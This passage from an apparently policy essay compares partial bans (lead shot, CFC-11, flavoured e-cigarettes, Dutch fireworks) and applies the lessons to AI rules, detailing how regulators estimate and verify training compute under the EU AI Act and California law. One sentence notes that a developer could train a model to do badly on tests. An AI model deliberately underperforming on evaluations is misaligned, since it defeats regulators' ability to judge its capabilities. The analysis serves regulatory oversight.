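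The buffer and the presumption therefore deal with much of the difficulty of enforcing a narrow rule when similar activity just outside it is lawful. The burden falls on people who shoot lawfully near wetlands, who must either change their ammunition or be ready to justify it. Each check becomes more productive, but officers still have to visit the marsh, and they may have to argue about whether a patch of damp ground is a wetland.

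### The voluntary transition and the wider ban

In February 2020, nine British shooting and rural organisations said they wanted their members to stop using lead shot on live quarry within five years. Each season, the SHOT-SWITCH research project tested pheasants on sale to find out what shot had killed them. Lead had killed more than 99% of them in the first two seasons and 94% in the third, according to the University of Cambridge's *Voluntary UK initiatives to phase out toxic lead shot for pheasant hunting*. *Outcomes from monitoring the fourth year of a five-year voluntary transition* reports 93% for the fourth season, and *The proportion of common pheasants shot using lead shotgun ammunition* reports 99% for the final season, 2024–25.

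It was legal to shoot these pheasants with lead, so they give a rough idea of how often British shooters use lead when the law allows it. If duck shooters would otherwise have behaved the same way, the 1999 ban and the voluntary efforts before it reduced the use of lead on ducks from nearly 100% to about 70%, with almost no enforcement. The comparison is crude because different people shoot ducks and pheasants, but it suggests that some shooters obeyed the ban simply because it was the law.

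The government has since given up on the partial ban. Junior environment minister Hardy notes in her statement of reasons, *Restriction decision* (2025), that compliance with the wetland laws is low. The Health and Safety Executive, the agency that advised her, had said that a full restriction would be easier to enforce because officials could enforce it at the point of sale. New regulations came into force on April 1, 2026, and will ban the sale and use of lead shot from April 1, 2029, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report*. They apply in England, Wales and Scotland, as Raptor Persecution UK's *UK Government confirms ban on sale & use of toxic lead ammunition* (2026) reports.

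Hardy removed several exceptions that could have weakened the ban. She banned indoor use of lead shot, even though it does little damage outdoors, because shops could otherwise have kept selling cartridges "for indoor use" that people then fired outside. She kept an exception for elite athletes, since some Olympic events require lead shot. There are only about 50 such athletes, and they and their suppliers must give details to the agency.

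The new law still contains narrow rules where the government thought it could enforce them. It will ban large-calibre lead bullets for shooting live animals but allow them at outdoor target ranges that control the lead. The agency found strong evidence that shooters would not use target bullets on live animals, because they consider it inhumane or illegal. Permanent ranges must register to use the exemption, and Hardy excluded temporary ones because officials would struggle to inspect them. The law leaves out airgun pellets. The agency concluded that it could not monitor or enforce a restriction on them, because pellets for different uses are much more alike than bullets are and many more shops sell them.

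In November 2026 the European Commission also adopted a ban on the use and sale of lead gunshot from 2033, according to The Brussels Times' *Landmark EU lead gunshot ban targets 550,000 tonnes of pollution*. The ban does not cover bullets, and Lasi.lv's Latvian report *Svina skrotīm septiņi gadi* says it exempts sport shooting at ranges that keep the lead out of the environment.

### Rule design or lack of enforcement

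England had a narrow rule and almost no enforcement, so its results alone can't separate their effects. Comparing England with Denmark doesn't separate them either, because Denmark changed its law, ran an information campaign and had more cooperative hunters. A better test would compare people who face the same enforcement but have different lawful uses for lead, or people who face different enforcement under the same law.

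Strong and colleagues come close to making the first comparison by using chemical traces in mallards' tissues to distinguish reared birds from wild ones. Reared ducks usually come from driven shoots, where helpers flush birds over a line of waiting shooters, while specialist duck shooters kill more of the wild birds. Lead shot had killed 75% of the mallards that were probably reared and 48% of those that were probably wild. Driven-game shooters can lawfully use lead on pheasants, often on the same estates, which may explain much of the difference. Peer pressure in wildfowling clubs could also explain some of it.

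Even among wild mallards, nearly half had been killed with lead shot. Some shooters may use lead on ducks because they already carry it for other game, but that is a weaker explanation for specialist duck shooters, who had less reason to carry it. Lack of enforcement is a better explanation. Evidence from the Ebro delta supports it, because compliance with a partial ban rose there once rangers and local authorities put pressure on hunters.

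England's ban therefore failed most directly because the authorities hardly tried to enforce it. They rarely used their powers of entry or gave shooters any reason to fear a fine. Limiting the ban by species and place probably added to the violations, because shops still sold lead cartridges and shooters still carried them. It also made serious enforcement expensive, since officers had to deal with thousands of shooters spread over the countryside. *Wildlife, human and environmental costs of using lead ammunition* argues that a total ban would cost far less to enforce because responsibility would move to manufacturers and retailers. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much of the failure came from weak enforcement and how much from the rule's design, but even a better-designed rule would have needed enforcement.

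England will provide a better test after April 2029, when researchers can repeat the dealer surveys with many of the same shooters under a full ban. If the share of ducks killed with lead falls sharply while inspections remain rare, that will be strong evidence that the sales ban caused the drop. It won't be conclusive, because the penalties will change too. Burges Salmon's *Lead ammunition ban* explains that the new restriction comes under the UK's general chemicals law, which has its own criminal and civil penalties.

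## Other partial bans, and what carries over to AI

England's ban on lead shot depended on the species and the place. Other bans have been partial in different ways. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, gave countries different deadlines. American regulators singled out one type of e-cigarette, and Dutch municipalities banned people from using fireworks that shops could still sell.

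### CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11, a gas once used to propel aerosol sprays and make foam plastic, destroys the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop using it by 1996 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to the Australian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2020). For 14 years it was therefore legal in some countries and illegal in others. Smugglers took advantage of this difference in the 1990s by bringing CFCs into countries that had already phased them out.

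Global CFC-11 emissions still fell by about 85% while the deadlines differed. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated emissions of about 350,000 tonnes a year at the peak in the late 1980s and about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012. Old foam and equipment still held large amounts of the gas, which leaked out slowly.

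Countries report their own CFC production to the United Nations, and from 2006 the reported total was close to zero. Air measurements did not match those reports. At remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between 2015 and 2017. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew by half. Most emissions come from the north and air mixes slowly across the equator, so a widening difference suggests new emissions in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

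From these changes, Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year (±5,000) after 2012. Shifts in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the increase. The rest probably came from unreported production of new CFC-11. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years.

Finding out where the emissions came from took another year. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined air measurements with models that trace gases back to their source, and attributed at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already sent investigators to China. According to EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions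 in eastern China*, they found widespread illegal use of the gas by foam makers, mostly in the area the scientists later identified.

China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. But the inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production, and scientists couldn't say where the rest of the extra emissions had come from. The new foam holds much of the illegal gas and will leak it for many years. Estimates of the amount added to the world's stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

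By 2013 the ban was worldwide, so the illegal production was a failure of a nearly complete ban. The years before 2010 provide better evidence on partial bans, and it is mostly favourable. The early deadline applied only to developed countries, but they had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, so it covered much of the problem.

### The American policy on flavoured e-cigarettes

In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a policy against flavoured e-cigarettes, which were popular with teenagers. It targeted devices with a replaceable cartridge or pod, except those in tobacco or menthol flavours. Disposable e-cigarettes, which are thrown away when the liquid runs out, could still come in fruit or candy flavours. Cowan, May and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics associated with device type*, say the agency left disposables out because relatively few young people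 used them.

FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products* (2020) explains that a company already needed the agency's authorisation to sell any new tobacco product, so unauthorised disposables remained illegal under the policy. The agency was choosing which violations to pursue first. A disposable could also become a priority if its maker marketed it to minors or did too little to keep them from buying it.

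Flavours other than tobacco, mint and menthol fell to less than 1% of cartridge sales by the end of 2022, according to Cowan and colleagues. Over the same period, disposables rose from 24.7% to 51.8% of all e-cigarettes sold, and flavoured products remained above 70% of disposable sales.

The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which American students fill in at school, recorded a similar shift. *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020) reported that the share of high school e-cigarette users who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Among middle school users, it rose from 3.0% to 15.2%. But the share of high school students who used any e-cigarettes fell from 27.5% to 19.6%.

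Users of disposable devices rose from about 0.7% to 5.2% of all high school students, while users of other devices fell from about 26.8% to 14.4%. As a rough measure of displacement, the growth in disposables offset a little over a third of the fall in other devices.

Not all of this was due to the policy. Students answered the 2020 survey between January 16 and March 16, and some did so before the FDA began enforcement on February 6. *Characteristics of e-Cigarette Use Behaviors Among US Youth, 2020* gives other possible reasons for the overall decline, including a rise in the minimum buying age to 21 in December 2019 and an outbreak of lung injuries among vapers.

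Disposables remained the most common device among young users, with 53.7% mainly using them in 2021 and 55.3% in 2022, according to *Disposable e-cigarette use and associated factors*. In *Tobacco product use among middle and high school students*, Park-Lee, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that the share was 66.3% by 2025, although only 5.2% of students still used e-cigarettes. Glantz (2026), in *2025 NYTS highlights problems with FDA’s permissive policy toward e-cigarettes*, says the Trump administration stopped data collection for the 2025 survey in April 2025, but the researchers still had answers from 23,630 students.

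The narrow policy explains the initial jump in sales better than the later growth. From September 9, 2020, the FDA's enforcement priorities also included any e-cigarette whose maker had not applied for authorisation. Many flavoured disposables should then have been targets, yet their sales kept rising, probably in part because enforcement was weak.

In May 2026 the FDA stopped distinguishing between types of device. It withdrew the 2020 policy in *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), noting that young people's habits had changed. The agency now treats every unauthorised e-cigarette as a priority unless it qualifies for an exception, which is mainly for products whose applications have passed an initial check. A manufacturer can no longer escape the policy by changing the type of device. However, the FDA admits that it lacks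 the resources to pursue every unauthorised product.

### Dutch firework bans

Some Dutch municipalities used to ban people from setting off fireworks at New Year, but shops nationwide could still sell them in the last three days of December. A resident could buy fireworks lawfully and then commit an offence by lighting them at home. To enforce such a ban, officers had to catch people in the street on the busiest night of the year.

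The Netherlands has now banned the sale of most consumer fireworks as well as their use. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, according to the local news report *Landelijk vuurwerkverbod vanaf 1 augustus van kracht* (Westerwolde Actueel, 2026). It exempts only the lightest category, which includes sparklers. EU law does not let a member state ban that category, according to *Landelijk vuurwerkverbod is nu van kracht* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

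The lower house of parliament had set three conditions for the ban: an enforcement plan, fair compensation for firework sellers and a way for mayors to grant local exemptions (Blik op Nieuws, *Landelijk vuurwerkverbod voor consumenten gaat op 1 augustus in*, 2026). A neighbourhood association with an exemption can set off up to 200 kilograms of fireworks between 6 p.m. on New Year's Eve and 2 a.m., at a fixed distance from spectators.

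New Year 2026–27 is the first under the national ban, so nobody has yet been able to measure compliance. Firework sellers predict that customers will shop across the border, according to Westerwolde Actueel. If they do, the national ban will have the same weakness as the municipal bans, over a larger area. Twenty-six mayors in the province of Limburg have warned of enforcement problems. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the standard fine for a first offence of possessing up to 25 kilograms of fireworks is €100, but prosecutors set that amount before the new law and may revise it.

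### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Kind of line | Did sale stay legal? | How people detect breaches | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead shot in England | Species and place | Yes | Researchers X-ray ducks from dealers and analyse the pellets | Lead had killed 68–87% of the ducks tested |
| CFC-11 | Country until 2010, then a worldwide ban | In developing countries, until 2010 | Scientists measure the gas in the air | Emissions down 85% from the peak by 2002–2012; up about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012; back to the earlier level in 2019 |
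| Flavoured e-cigarettes in the US | Type of device | Disposables stayed on sale, though those without authorisation were illegal | Sales data and school surveys | Fruit and sweet flavours below 1% of cartridge sales; disposables up from 2.4% to 26.5% of high school users in a year |
| Dutch fireworks | Municipality until August 2026, then a national ban | Until August 2026 | Police and municipal officers patrol the streets | First test of the national ban is New Year 2026–27 |

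Rules aimed at producers and sellers worked better than the one aimed at users. Flavoured cartridges nearly disappeared from American shops and CFC-11 emissions fell by 85%, but English shooters still killed most of their ducks with lead shot. The cases differ in many other ways, though, and rangers in the Ebro delta did get hunters to obey a partial ban on lead shot.

The e-cigarette figures also show that a compliance rate can be misleading. The cartridge sales that the policy was meant to stop had almost ended, so anyone who looked only at cartridges would have judged it a success. AI rules could be misjudged in the same way, since chipmakers have designed products that fall just below American export limits. A regulator needs to measure the activity it wants to reduce, including the versions just outside the rule.

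Official reports overstated compliance in two of the cases. British ministers passed on reports of high compliance with the lead-shot ban, and governments reported almost no CFC-11 production while emissions were rising. In both cases, scientists found the violations without relying on information from the violators.

The four cases are evidence of how people get round narrow rules, but they don't show how often partial bans fail. Failed bans are more likely to be studied, because a charity that suspects widespread cheating has a reason to pay for a survey, while few researchers look at a ban that people quietly obey. Undetected violations create a bias in the other direction, because they look like compliance. Before 2018, for example, a list of successful bans would probably have included the one on CFC-11.

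### How well the analogy with AI holds

AI rules with a high compute threshold bind far fewer people than the bans on lead shot or fireworks. The firms they cover are more like CFC producers than shooters, which is encouraging for AI regulators. But unreported producers made the illegal CFC-11, so watching known firms is enough only if it is very hard for an unknown firm to enter. That is true of frontier training today. It is less true for export controls, because a chip can pass through several resellers and many customers can rent the same machine.

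Price also helps AI regulators. Shotgun cartridges are too cheap to track individually, but a cluster capable of frontier training is so expensive that the supplier can reasonably keep track of the buyer. However, a shooter can fire a cartridge only once, while a chip lasts for years and its owner can resell it, so a chip that escapes the controls can contribute to many forbidden training runs. A finished model is even harder to trace, because anyone who has the file can easily copy it.

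Breaches are harder to detect for AI than for CFC-11. The gas stays in the atmosphere for an average of about 57 years, according to the main calculations by Montzka and colleagues, and spreads around the world. Scientists in Hawaii could therefore detect a change in Asian emissions without entering a factory or asking permission. A training run leaves no comparable trace outside the building, because power use alone doesn't show what the chips are doing. If a developer keeps its model for internal use, outsiders also can't obtain it for testing, as researchers could when they bought ducks from a dealer.

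Regulators would therefore have to create the evidence themselves, for example by requiring records of computation that an inspector can check. The history of CFC-11 suggests the evidence would need to be detailed enough to identify who is responsible. Scientists knew that emissions had risen before they could say which region was responsible, and even then they traced only about half of the increase. Similarly, a reliable estimate of the world's total training compute could reveal a large unreported run without identifying the developer.

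Whether AI developers would gain more from a breach than shooters did depends on the rule. A developer that ignores a reporting duty may gain as little as an English shooter did by using lead, and it is much easier to identify and fine, so reporting rules are probably easier to enforce than these cases suggest. Prohibitions are probably harder to enforce than the cases suggest, because none of the four bans required anyone to give up something as valuable as a frontier model.

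Late detection was still useful for CFC-11. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and scientists published their discovery in 2018. Because the damage builds up slowly, stopping production still prevented most of the harm that further years of it would have done. A regulator who discovered an illegal AI training run five years late would be in a much worse position. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest runs would be about 1,000 times larger by then. The developer could have used the forbidden model throughout those years, and somebody might have copied or stolen it. An order to delete the model would then achieve little.

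A violation discovered late could still lead to a fine, which might deter a company that expects to be in business five years later. A fine would be less effective against a government or a developer that had moved beyond the regulator's reach. Some delay is acceptable under reporting rules, because a missing document may still be useful when it arrives late. To enforce a ban on training, a regulator would have to detect the run before it finished, which might be within 100 days.

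## Counting and checking the compute used in training

No instrument gives the exact amount of compute used in training, so a developer has to estimate it to know whether a threshold applies, and a regulator needs some way to check the estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed guide to the problem. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its recommendations are the experts' own, and the Commission does not have to follow them.

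### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer first makes a prediction and then works out how to adjust the model's parameters. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter and the adjustment about four, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

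Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation for Llama gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the formula. A larger error is possible with a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The developer should count only those parameters.

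The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. If we assume, for illustration, that Meta's chips ran at 40% utilisation for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, the result is close to the first estimate:

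16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6) ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20% utilisation the same cluster would have performed 2.0 × 10^25 operations in that time, and at 60% it would have performed 5.9 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, could therefore tell that the total fell between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American states' threshold of 10^26, but could not calculate it precisely. The outsider would also need to know the number format, since chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

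Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier research found that the methods usually agree within a factor of two. An error of that size could easily change the legal position of a model near the threshold, though not Llama's.

To reduce the error, the experts would require developers to report both estimates and would then combine them. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together) in their main text, but the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure, in their annex. If a developer's hardware estimate is 1.3 × 10^25 and its model-based estimate is 8 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. A regulator that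 wanted two estimates would have to specify how to combine them.

Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware estimate if a regulator had to choose one method. It is simple and counts all the computation on the developer's chips, whatever training technique the developer used. It also reveals less about the model's design and training data. But it can't show which operations went into which part of the work, and the counting rules sometimes depend on that.

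### What belongs in the total

The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble extends the count to activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore probably counts, though the Act does not specify whether a developer may ignore very small amounts.

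California's SB 53 adds later training to a model's compute total, including the developer's "other material modifications" to an earlier model. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 the following year would then have a frontier model, even though neither stage alone passes the threshold of 10^26. The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would not have applied here because it covered fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold.

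Training after pre-training used to add little to a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training, mainly to improve its reasoning, and a rule that counted only pre-training would miss that share.

For new techniques, the experts suggest counting a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why they include training material. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took only about 10^11. Counting only the computation that changed the parameters would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

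Under this test, a developer wouldn't count experiments it abandoned, because they did not change the finished model. If it merged several models built from the same original, it would count the original's training once and add the separate training each model received. But if it built a mixture of experts from existing models, it would count only the largest. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25, although training them took 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute this way. They chose the rule because it is practical, and because combining existing models may not create new abilities.

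Synthetic data is more contentious. This is training material that an AI model has generated, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to make it if the data could equally well train a different model. They argue that a company that makes its own data should not have a higher total than one that buys the same data. The amount to count would also be hard to define, because a developer might generate 100 answers and keep only the best.

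The experts acknowledge that recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation, so developers who followed their advice and left it out of their count would be taking a legal risk. Leaving it out could also make the threshold easier to avoid, since a developer could move compute from training a model to generating better data for it. The recital's broader rule counts that compute, but it requires developers to keep records of data generation that outsiders would find hard to check.

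Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This would save work, but a developer near a threshold would still need to estimate those operations. If it had tracked 9 × 10^24 operations and the untracked ones made up 19% of the total, the full figure would be about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A hardware estimate would normally reveal the difference.

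### When a modified model becomes a new one

Most companies that work with AI models adapt somebody else's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a company that adapts a model takes on a developer's legal duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission, the only body that can enforce these duties, says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them risks a dispute with it.

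A company takes on the duties if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission decides this case by case. It will generally presume a significant change if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* that businesses making small modifications should not face an undue burden.

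A company that can't reasonably estimate how much compute went into the original model can use fixed values instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the value as one-third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is one-third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language, images or video as general-purpose.

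The one-third test allows very large modifications to very large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without triggering the presumption, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the European threshold. The Commission could still find a significant change, because the test is only a presumption, but the company could reasonably argue that it had relied on the published figure.

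If the original model was an ordinary general-purpose model, a company that passes the one-third threshold needs to cover only its modification in its documentation, summary of training data and copyright policy. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission.

Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed a lower figure for the related question of when fine-tuning should count towards a model's total compute. They start from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. On that curve, 14.4% more compute reduces the error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance. They round this up and recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. On the same curve, adding the Commission's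 one-third would reduce the error by about 4%.

Both figures depend on an average relationship between compute and general ability, but fine-tuning can change a particular skill with much less compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% using about 2% of the original training compute. A percentage test is easy to apply, but it won't reliably show whether a modification has made a model more dangerous in one area.

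### Gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that let developers train a capable model with less compute. All of them have legitimate uses, so a regulator could not simply ban them. The savings below are approximate because most of the experiments they come from weren't designed to measure them.

| Technique | Estimated saving | What a cumulative total covers | Proposed answer |
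|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of an existing model | Depends on the model | The original training and probably the fine-tuning | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
| Training a new model with the help of an older one | Up to about tenfold | The new model's own training | Regulate the new model if the older one was above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
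| Adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it | 20–76% | Both stages of training | Lower the European threshold to 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Counting cumulative compute works well against a developer that splits one large training run into smaller stages. It works less well when the total is small but the model performs like one trained with far more compute. The most important case is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older, usually larger one. The new model may fall below the threshold even if the older one was above it. Distillation is also hard to fit into California's law, because the developer is training a new model, not modifying the old one.

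Of the two proposed answers to distillation, regulating a new model according to the older model's compute is easier to justify, because it applies only where the older model was above the threshold. The other proposal, a threshold ten times lower, would also cover developers who had only ever worked with smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the lower threshold manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but they warned that many more might adopt techniques such as distillation because they are cheap. Under either proposal, the regulator would also have to find out how the developer trained the model.

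The remaining gap they describe is inference, which better counting of training compute cannot close.

### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The regulator has to check that a declared compute total is correct and that nobody has left a large training run undeclared. Some methods can help with both.

| Method | Task | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare several estimates of the same run | Declared totals | Usable now |
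| Obtain workload records from cloud companies | Declared totals | Largely feasible technically, but the EU's legal authority is unclear |
| Require cloud companies to identify large customers | Undeclared runs | Banks already do something similar; would need new law and foreign cooperation |
| Map large computing clusters | Undeclared runs | Partly possible now from public information |
| Estimate compute from a model's test scores | Both | Possible in principle, with large uncertainty |
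| Protect whistleblowers | Both | EU law already does this |
| Record activity on the chips and inspect the records | Both | Still research |

The simplest check is whether a developer's figures agree with each other. The Commission can ask for the figures and calculate the compute itself, once from the number of chips, their utilisation and the training time, and again from the number of parameters and the amount of data. It can also compare the results with the energy used in training, which the Act requires developers to document. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach.

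That leaves a lot of room for error or deceit, since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. A developer that understated only one estimate would gain less, because the geometric mean of the two would still reflect the accurate one. For example, if it had used 3 × 10^25 operations but cut one estimate to 6 × 10^24, the mean would still be 1.3 × 10^25. But if the developer falsified both estimates consistently, this check would not detect it, and the regulator would need evidence from somebody else.

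When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company could provide evidence of how much compute the developer used. It already knows how many chips the customer has, how they are networked and how long the customer uses them, because it needs this information for billing. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, all in use for weeks, would suggest a large training run. The records would give the regulator only an upper limit on the run's size, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. More detailed measurements of activity on the machines could make the estimate more precise.

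Cloud records are not always independent, because some AI developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider or have close commercial ties to it. The EU also has limited reach, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request records from their cloud providers to prove their own compliance. This would help honest developers show that they had told the truth, but a dishonest developer could choose not to request the records.

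### Finding an undeclared run

Undeclared training runs are harder to investigate because the regulator starts with no named developer, model or figures to check. It has to work out who could have carried out a large run, then find out whether any of them did.

Customer checks by cloud companies would help with the first step. Banks must already verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and regulators could require cloud companies to do the same for anyone renting more than a set amount of compute. The checks might cover who ultimately owns the customer and what it plans to do with the chips. President Biden's revoked order called for a basic version of these checks, under which American cloud companies would have had to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report the training to the government.

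Customer checks would not cover a developer that owns its chips. To find those developers, regulators could compile a map of large clusters from company announcements, chip sales and mandatory reports. Meta, for instance, announced plans to acquire 350,000 H100s. Satellite images and energy data might reveal unreported clusters, though Erben and colleagues would reserve such intrusive monitoring for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

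The map would not solve the second step, because owning a large cluster is lawful. A cluster like the one Meta used for Llama, running at 40% utilisation, takes about 18 days to perform 10^25 operations. Its owner could train an undeclared model between two legitimate projects without changing the map. To rule this out, the regulator would need records of how every large cluster was used throughout the year, including clusters outside Europe, whereas checking a declared total requires only one developer's records of one run.

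The European rules make the task easier in one respect, because a company that sells an undeclared model in Europe has to let people use it, which means the regulator can test it. Performance tends to rise with training compute, so a model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest is worth investigating. Testing could also help the regulator find models whose developers declared nothing.

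Test scores can't prove a violation. A surprisingly good score can come from better algorithms or data rather than more compute, and distillation can give a model the performance of one trained with about ten times as much compute. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Scores are best used to decide which developers to investigate, and they don't help with models that developers keep for internal use.

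An employee may know about such a model and could tell the regulator which run to look for. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether employees of AI developers and cloud companies need more protection. Whistleblowing is one of the cheapest methods, but a regulator can't plan inspections around it or treat a lack of complaints as proof of compliance.

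A more complete system would record each chip's activity and let inspectors compare the records with what the developer declared. It would also track where the chips went, so that a developer couldn't use unrecorded ones. Erben and colleagues think this could detect false totals and undeclared runs. But the technology isn't ready, and governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world would have to cooperate. For now, European regulators can question a declared total fairly well, but they have no reliable way to show that every large run has been declared.

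### Notification and enforcement

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that its model will reach it. The Act does not say exactly when a developer "knows" this. Three to twelve months before training, a developer may know only how much computing capacity will be available. It becomes much more certain about how much compute the training will use once it has chosen a design, run small experiments and reserved the chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers reach this point between a few days and four weeks before training starts, and recommend that they first notify the Commission then.

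A developer that became certain three days before training that its model would cross the threshold could lawfully notify the Commission eleven days into the run. This delay matters less under the AI Act than it would under a ban, because the Act lets the training continue. The early notice still gives the Commission time to prepare, and the developer can supply final figures afterwards. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk, so the developer may not avoid the heavier duties.

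The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. It can also demand the documents and data behind a compute estimate. An information request is therefore the natural first step in checking a suspicious total, even before the Commission has any evidence from a cloud company or an employee.

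The AI Office may have many compute totals to check. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. A small team could examine every notification for 25 models, but with 2,000 it would have to choose a sample and rely on comparing developers' self-reported figures.

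California's law took effect in January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws that anyone could have broken by December. It does not require developers to report their compute to the state, which makes enforcement harder because California has no declared total to compare with other evidence. If a company claimed that its model's training compute fell below 10^26 operations, the state's attorney general, who alone can sue for the law's civil penalties, would have to obtain the company's records and reconstruct the figure.

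## Hardware thresholds and training spread over many sites

Outsiders can see little of a training run, but a large data centre is hard to hide. Regulators can therefore add a cluster threshold, which requires anyone with hardware above a set capacity to register it. Inspectors then know which sites to check. Failing to register is also a violation in itself, so a regulator that finds an unregistered site doesn't have to work out how many operations it performed.

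According to Ansari, President Biden's revoked order set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, for clusters whose machines were joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below that size could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so its owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

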